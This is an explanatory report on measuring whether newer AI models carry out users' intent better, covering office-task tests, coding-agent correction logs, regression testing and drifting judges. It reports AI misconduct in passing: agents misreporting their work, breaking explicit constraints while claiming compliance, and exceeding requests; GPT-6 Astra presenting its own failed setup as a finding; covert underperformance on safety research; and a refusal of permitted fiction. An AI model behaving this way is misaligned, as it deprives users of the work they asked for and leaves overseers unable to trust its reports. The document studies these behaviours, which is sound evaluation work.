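Epoch AI has an advantage when it tests models on its own work, because it knows what it wants. In Hong's November 2026 test on office tasks, people graded the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index.

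Hong and colleagues reported in October, however, that the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65 percent in an earlier round. Those versions also had similar index scores. Models with nearly the same index score can therefore be equally useful to an employer or differ greatly in usefulness.

The scores would mean that Anthropic's update added 17 points and OpenAI's added none only if the tasks and the grading stayed the same. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks once a model can do them makes a test show less progress than the model's users experience.

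The score is the share of items on a grading list that the output satisfies, and it reflects both intent-fidelity and skill. One failure in the October round was a failure of intent-fidelity. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The examples showed that Epoch AI wanted simple graphics, but the model did not infer this from them.

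GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A fuller description of the experiment from Epoch AI might not have prevented this, because GPT-6 Astra set up the experiment badly and misinterpreted the results.

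The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with LLM judges.

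These preferences come from one small organisation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare an agent's output on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. When the test first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent.

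Part of that progress may come from the newer models' stronger supporting software. The evaluators also stand in for the clients who commissioned the projects.

Much of the gap between the scores of 65 and 82 percent at Epoch AI and the 15.8 percent on freelance work may come from how the tests count success. If a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only about 14 percent of jobs. At 65 percent per requirement, it will meet all ten in about 1 percent. A moderate difference in the share of requirements met can therefore lead to a very large difference in how often someone can use the work without fixing it.

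### Corrections in real coding sessions

Programmers often tell an agent when it has done the wrong thing, and some publish the records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. A language model classified the users' messages. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

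The 46 percent is not a failure rate, because even a perfect model would receive many messages containing information it could not have had. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction if the user redirects the agent or provides missing information, whereas the classification rules in *SWE-WhatIf* exclude such information if the agent could not have had it. If a traveller first mentions a grandmother in Xi'an after reading a plan, the message could count as a correction under Baumann and colleagues' definition but not under the *SWE-WhatIf* rules.

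How often users correct a model also depends on the type of work. Users pushed back 74 percent of the time on the visible parts of an application, such as its layout. Some of these messages may reflect criteria drift rather than a mistake by the agent. A model that does more design work than another will probably receive more corrections even if it is equally good.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what went wrong in 20,574 sessions, including those in the first release of Baumann and colleagues' data. GPT-5.4 searched for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates, some because GPT-5.4 had criticised behaviour that the developer never complained about. Experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 percent of that sample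 to be genuine.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an episode can belong to several categories. In 44 percent of the cases where the agent misread the developer, the request had left out something important. For example, one developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, which is also a sensible reading of the word.

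Over all episodes, though, Tang and colleagues attributed 36.5 percent to a failure to follow a clear instruction and only 15.4 percent to an underspecified one. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. These shares suggest that missing information is not the main cause of visible trouble in programming. The evidence is limited, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgement of the cause only 72 percent of the time and could not determine a cause for more than a quarter of the episodes. Developers may also complain more readily about a broken rule than about a small error they can fix themselves.

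Most of these problems wasted developers' time and reduced their trust but did not damage the software. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Among the episodes with a recorded resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 percent. The low level of damage therefore depends on developers reading the agent's work and objecting when something is wrong.

Some people never write an objection. *Wink* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the "Dislike" button in a coding tool. The researchers read disliked sessions and found, among other faults, agents that made edits nobody had asked for or got stuck repeating the same actions. Pressing a button takes less effort than writing a correction, but researchers then have to work out what the person disliked.

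### Whether corrections are becoming rarer

Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved a great deal in that period, so the decline may reflect better models. It may also reflect a change in the tools people used. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in code editors, and became much more common towards the end of the period. That change would lower the overall rate even if no agent had improved.

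Broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the episodes, both overall and within each type of tool. These failures did not necessarily become more frequent, because the total was falling. A larger share can accompany a lower rate. For instance, broken constraints accounted for 49 percent of episodes at the command line and 32 percent in editors, but multiplying these shares by the number of episodes per message gives roughly 0.025 broken constraints per message at the command line and 0.043 in editors.

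Baumann and colleagues' figures do not show a clear trend either. The share of agent-written code that survived into the version the developer saved rose from 44 percent in their first release, in April 2026, to 59 percent by September. But pushback also seems to have risen slightly over the same months, from 41 percent of turns to 46 percent, though the 41 percent comes from Tang and colleagues' quotation of the first release. The rate of interruptions was stable.

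The two releases describe different groups of people. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 percent. Developers also delegated more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months. Agents' code survives more often in these sessions, which may mean the code is better or that the developer has not read it closely.

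The dataset may omit the worst failures, because it excludes sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work and saved none of it. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this average would fall to 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero.

Silent overrides are also missing from the data unless the developer notices them. In 28 percent of the episodes where someone caught an agent misreporting its work, the agent had also broken a constraint, often while claiming to have met it. A newer model could receive fewer corrections because it does what people want or because its departures are harder to spot, and counting corrections would not show which.

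None of this evidence includes a count of corrections for each successive model. Tang and colleagues did not attempt one because most of their records do not name the model, and Claude models produced 95 percent of the responses in the records that do. Even with better records, a simple count would be misleading.

### Better models get harder work

Users choose models partly by the difficulty of the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects Claude Opus 5.5 to be about as good as Fable 5.2 for most everyday purposes, but recommends the latter for difficult, complex or long tasks. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes choosing among Claude models this way and using Fable to direct smaller models that do the routine work.

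This can make a better model look worse. Suppose a company gives its old model mostly easy tasks and its new one mostly hard tasks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Tasks | Old model: corrected / total | New model: corrected / total |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 / 80 (10%) | 1 / 20 (5%) |
| Hard | 10 / 20 (50%) | 32 / 80 (40%) |
| All | 18 / 100 (18%) | 33 / 100 (33%) |

The new model needs fewer corrections on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall correction rate is almost twice as high. Sorting tasks by difficulty would solve the problem in this example. The problem is harder to solve in real logs because people also use a new model for tasks they would never have tried with the old one, so the old model has no results on those tasks for comparison.

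### What developers say about their own models

Model developers see far more use than outside researchers do, and they sometimes describe how a new model treats instructions. In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, published in April 2025, OpenAI told programmers that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had more freely inferred what people meant. It advised programmers to state clearly what they wanted if the model did something different.

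Interpreting the same prompt more literally can make a model better or worse at carrying out the user's intent, which might explain some of the regressions Yang and colleagues measured between versions of GPT-4o.

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's guidance during a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI says Astra can take in new requirements, change direction and answer side questions without losing track of the overall task. The description of the earlier models fits what Tack and colleagues found when simulated users switched tasks. The claim about Astra comes from a launch announcement, though, and OpenAI later found that the model was covertly doing worse work on safety research.

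Praise from early customers is even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the testimonials for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, praise it for understanding the user's intent, but adds that AI wrote them.

### Votes and complaints

Many rankings of models rely on public votes. On sites such as LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. One strength of this method is that the voter knows what they meant. Another is that both models get the same prompt, so neither gets a harder task.

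But a vote shows only which answer someone preferred, possibly for its tone, layout or length. Voters are also self-selected. People who enjoy comparing chatbots may ask for different things than people who use one for work do, so a model can win many votes by suiting the first group without serving the second any better.

Complaints have similar problems and also lack a direct comparison. In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush wrote that Anthropic's recent models misread the author's intent more than ever. Claude had refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. In a poll with the article, 36 percent of voters agreed that Claude had become too preachy, 14 percent had run into a problem only once or twice, and 39 percent had had no trouble.

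The poll is weak evidence because its 168 votes came from people who had opened an article about Claude getting worse. When Grush repeated the prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, it wrote the story without objecting, so one refusal may reflect chance more than a change between models. Grush had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is not a steady decline from older versions to newer ones.

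Jozefiak, by contrast, was struck by how rarely Fable 5's output needed fixing. Both accounts can be accurate, because Grush was writing fiction about religion and Jozefiak was running a programming agent. Testers can use a complaint like Grush's to choose a request, then run that request many times on both the old and the new model to see whether anything has changed.

People are also most likely to complain in the weeks after a release, when they are still using prompts they wrote for the previous model. In the image experiment, such prompts achieved only about half of the improvement. A prompt that someone has spent months tuning for one model could work less well on its successor. That person may be right that the new model is less useful to them today, even if they would prefer it after a few weeks of practice.

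## How to compare one model generation with the next

Suppose a travel company uses a language model to plan trips and wants to know whether the model's successor would carry out customers' intent more faithfully. The company can't find out from complaints and correction rates, because customers may bring harder requests to the new model. It needs an experiment in which both models plan the same trips for the same people.

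### Recording the intent

Each participant first types a request as they normally would, such as one line asking for a plan for a week in China in July. An interviewer then helps them write a full brief, which lists their requirements and marks the ones a plan must meet to be of any use. If participants wrote the brief first, they would probably put more of it into the request. They must also finish the brief before they see a plan, because people often change their criteria to fit what they read.

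Some participants won't know what they want until they see a draft. The company can let them amend their briefs after reading plans from both models in random order. It can then score every plan against both the original and amended briefs. If one model outscores the other only against the amended briefs, it may have helped people discover what they want, which is useful but differs from carrying out their original intent.

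The participants should include people with unusual wishes, and the company should report their results separately. Otherwise a higher average could hide worse plans for customers who want to visit factories.

### Running both models

Each model then works on every trip in three ways.

| What the model receives | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| The full brief | How well it carries out stated requirements |
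| The short request | Also how well it guesses the unstated ones |
| The short request, with the chance to ask questions | Also how well it asks and uses the answers |

The person or simulator answering the questions has to follow the same rules for both models, such as revealing only what a model asks about. The company should keep the last two rows separate, because a model that sensibly asks about the budget gets no answer under the second condition.

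*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software, warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly than its predecessor or read ambiguous wording differently. The company should therefore run its old standing instructions to the model on both models, then spend equal effort adapting them to the new model and run the adapted version on both. As in the image experiment, this separates the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts. Running the old instructions on the new model also shows what customers would get on the day of the switch.

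Both models should have the same tools and reasoning effort setting, but models can do different amounts of work at the same setting. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, set three OpenAI models to medium effort. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 7,653 tokens (pieces of text) per answer and GPT-5.5 averaged 3,705. Testers can also compare the models at equal cost, or each at its best setting, as long as they report which comparison they made.

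### Scoring the plans

Raters should not know which model wrote a plan. The company can remove model names, give all plans the same layout and shuffle them. For each requirement, raters record whether the plan meets it, changes it with a note or changes it without one.

An LLM judge can do much of this work if people check samples of its verdicts for each model separately. The judge should also be independent of the new model's training. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when developers have optimised a model for a score, a gain on that score needs to be confirmed with a different measure.

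### When the choice of measure decides the answer

Suppose the plans receive the following average scores out of 100.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brief | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Short request | 36 | 54 | +18 |
| Points lost with the short request | 24 | 36 | +12 |
| Share of the full-brief score retained | 60% | 60% | None |

Someone could use these results to argue that the new model is better, worse or no different at handling incomplete requests. It scores 18 points higher on them than the old model, but it loses more points when details are missing, and both models keep the same share of their scores on complete requests.

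The second row matters most for customers who write short requests, and it shows that the new model comes closer to what they want. The third row shows what they could gain by writing more. A full brief added 24 points with the old model and adds 36 with the new one, so customers now have more reason to write one.

The share retained is meant to isolate intent inference. If the scores are success rates, the old model might infer the right trip 60 percent of the time and plan it well 60 percent of the time, which gives 36 percent. The new model would then plan well 90 percent of the time but still infer the right trip only 60 percent of the time, so the whole improvement would come from better planning.

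That reading depends on several assumptions. A generic plan may satisfy some customers even if the model infers nothing, and the trips that are hard to guess may also be hard to plan. The 60 percent could also be the most any model can achieve from the short requests without asking questions. The ratio can make a weak model look good. A model that scores 10 with the full brief and 8 with the short request retains 80 percent, but either model in the table would be a better choice.

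A tester can measure inference more directly by comparing the models on short requests only for trips that both plan well from the full brief. The tester should use separate runs to select those trips, so that a lucky result does not affect both the selection and the comparison. The company should choose which measure to use before it sees the results.

### Two hundred trips

Suppose the company runs 200 short requests once on each model and counts a plan as a success if it meets every essential requirement.

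| | New model succeeds | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Old model fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 70 to 75 percent across the 200 trips. Both models had the same result on 150 trips, so only the other 50 help determine which is better. The newer model succeeded on 30 of those and the older model on 20. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 20 percent of the time (an exact two-sided p-value of 0.20). The five-point gain could therefore easily be chance.

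The models may still differ, because an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. If the true rates matched those in the table, the company would need about 780 trips to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Scoring ten requirements per trip would not provide 2,000 independent observations from 200 trips, because misinterpreting a trip tends to cause several missed requirements at once.

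The company also has to consider the 20 trips that only the old model planned well. Researchers have reported such losses as a share of three different totals:

- *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which calls these cases *negative flips*, divides them by all the items, which gives 20 out of 200, or 10 percent.
- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the old model's successes, which gives 20 out of 140, or one in seven.
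- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new model's failures, which gives 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

The second figure matters most to existing customers because it estimates how often something that used to work will stop working. But it comes from single runs, so some of the losses it counts are due to chance. If both models succeeded half the time on 80 of the trips, single runs would produce about 20 apparent losses and 20 apparent gains, even though the models were equally reliable on those trips.

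### Repeating the runs

Asking each model the same questions several times shows which losses are real and which are due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Although these overall gains were small, Cacioli classified 21 percent of the questions as reliably changed for Llama and 28 percent for Qwen, with almost as many losses as gains. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law.

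Cacioli's test is lenient in places. For Qwen, it counted a shift of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but if a model gets a question right half the time, chance alone would produce a shift at least that large in about half of all comparisons. Most of the changes were far larger, though, and half of those for Qwen were shifts of at least nine answers in ten.

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items covering knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with 50 runs per item. They used a stricter test, counting a change as reliable only if it moved the success rate by at least 20 points and was statistically significant after a correction for testing many items. When they shuffled the model labels at random, they found essentially no reliable changes. The table shows their results for the 300 prompts of IFBench, the test of unusual rules.

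| Update | Change in average score | Prompts reliably better | Prompts reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Even the update that raised the average made results reliably worse on one prompt in 12. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change, so these shares are probably higher than a typical user would see.

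The fall in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how strictly the test treated formatting. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under IFBench's second scoring method, which ignores minor differences in format. The regression would be real for a company whose software reads the output automatically, but a person reading the same answers might not notice it. The full brief should therefore say whether the exact format matters.

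Running each model only once would have missed most of the losses. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses across the three tests and three updates. When they picked one run at random for each model, the older model succeeded and the newer one failed on only 87 of these. The single runs also produced 88 other apparent losses, including eight on items where the newer model was reliably better.

How many runs a tester needs depends on the question. A tester comparing averages usually learns more from adding new trips than from repeating old ones, since repeats can't show how the models do on other trips. But the tester needs repeats to show that the new model does worse on a particular trip. With three runs per model, even a change from three successes to three failures has a p-value of 0.10. With five runs per model, a change from all successes to all failures has a p-value below 0.01, though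 a tester who checks hundreds of trips needs a stricter threshold.

### Regression tests

Programmers routinely rerun old tests after changing software to check that nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) credits Bansal and colleagues with introducing the related idea of *backward compatibility* for AI in 2019. They argued that an update can damage trust and overall performance even when the model becomes more accurate, because people don't expect its new mistakes. Some losses are normal, because two models that differ only in their random starting values before training can succeed on different items.

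*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompts or source documents change. The tester checks for broken requirements rather than identical text. For the travel company, the set might include a customer who needs a visa reminder and one who uses a wheelchair. The company could accept slightly worse style but refuse to switch if the new model leaves out step-free access.

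A fixed set of this kind helps preserve what already works, but it measures progress poorly. Its tasks were chosen because the old model failed them or because customers came to rely on how it handled them. To estimate which model is better overall, the company needs a fresh sample of trips.

Developers can also try to prevent losses. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when an update brought only a small overall improvement. To reduce them, it trained an extra component that keeps the new model closer to the old one's correct answers. Cacioli notes that this reduced the losses by up to 40 percent.

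To save on testing, a company could try to predict which requests the new model will get wrong and send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals on six updates of small open models, and none worked well in every case. One signal was the new model's confidence, which they tested on a set of multiple-choice questions. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, given one that the new model got wrong and one that it got right, the new model was less confident on the wrong one 82 to 85 percent of the time. Over all the questions, where a tester doesn't know which ones the old model got right, confidence identified the newly wrong answer only about 60 percent of the time, not far above chance. A company therefore can't rely on such signals in place of testing.

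### Tests that become too easy or leak

A test loses its value for comparing models when nearly all of them pass it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score close to the highest level reached and their scores are too close to tell apart. They calculate a saturation index, *S*, from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

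S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues' claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how they estimate uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 86 percent on 1,000 items, their index is about 0.79, which they classify as high. With the real number of items, it would be below 0.001. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

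Xu and Wu checked for this problem more directly. They ran 30 items from each candidate test ten times on all three models and counted the items on which at least one model succeeded between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Only two of the 30 items from MMLU-Pro, a popular knowledge test, met this condition, compared with 17 from IFBench. The travel company could run a similar pilot, but it should not keep only the trips that the old model failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so almost any other model would seem better.

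Developers also stop reporting results on tests that have become too easy, which leaves fewer shared scores for comparing generations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500, although a developer can have other reasons for leaving a test out.

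A newer model may also have seen a published test during training, which researchers call *contamination*. This is especially harmful when a test hides part of the intent. If the full briefs are online, a model may include factory visits because it has read the brief, and the tester will mistake this for good inference. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private tests, and keeping a test private may still prevent this kind of leak. The company can also write new briefs after both models are trained and compare the results with those on older briefs of similar difficulty. If the new model is ahead only on the older briefs, contamination is a likely explanation.

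### Judges that fall behind

A scoring method that is accurate when new can become inaccurate as the models change. The best-documented case is GenEval, an automatic test of whether image generators draw what a prompt describes. Its software detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colour and position. When *GenEval* appeared in 2023, the software agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of images, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88 percent.

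Two years later, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators. For the two oldest generators, the automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score. For the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points lower than the human score (75.4 against 93.1). The detection software was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them. In one example, it mistook a table drawn by a newer generator for a bench.

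The error was large enough to reverse a ranking. A generator called Bagel beat Gemini by 78.8 to 75.4 on the automatic score, but human judges rated Gemini more accurate, by 93.1 to 87.7. The error also hid that the test had become too easy. With more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8 percent of the images from each of the four most advanced generators correct.

Kamath and colleagues then tried three newer judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When a judge decided whether an image matched the whole prompt, it agreed less with people about images from generators released after it. The decline was smaller when the judge answered a separate question about each object, attribute and relation. This is another reason to score requirements separately, though they warn that such scores could also drift over a longer period.

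Something similar happens with text. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse with answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on stronger models' answers improved accuracy on the same pairs by up to 7.6 points, so outdated training caused part of the drop, though the newer answers may also be harder to judge. The judges were fairly small and specially trained, and the answers were objectively right or wrong, so the effect on judgements of intent could be larger or smaller.

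Replacing the judge with a newer model can also make its grades match people's less often, depending on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, the judges graded how relevant a passage was to a search. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as people 55.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 35.6 percent. The correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that GPT-5 Mini ordered the passages in much the same way but used the grades differently. With another prompt, GPT-5 Mini agreed with people more often than GPT-4o Mini did.

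If a company scored the old model's plans last year with one judge and the new model's plans this year with another, it could mistake a change in grading for a change in how faithfully the models carry out intent. It should keep the old plans, have people check a single judge on plans from both models, and then use that judge to score both sets again.

### Models that change during the test

A model can change while its name stays the same. *AI Assurance* notes that providers sometimes update the models they host without publishing what changed, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and keeping a few test cases that would reveal a change in the model's characteristic behaviour.

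The order of the runs matters for the same reason. Xu and Wu ran their tests over two weeks in the summer of 2026, finishing one model before starting the next. If a provider changed something halfway through, they could not separate the effect of that change from the difference between models. The travel company can alternate between the two models and run the same small set of trips at the beginning and the end. It should also save every output with its date, prompt and settings, because the old model may no longer be available when the next one arrives.
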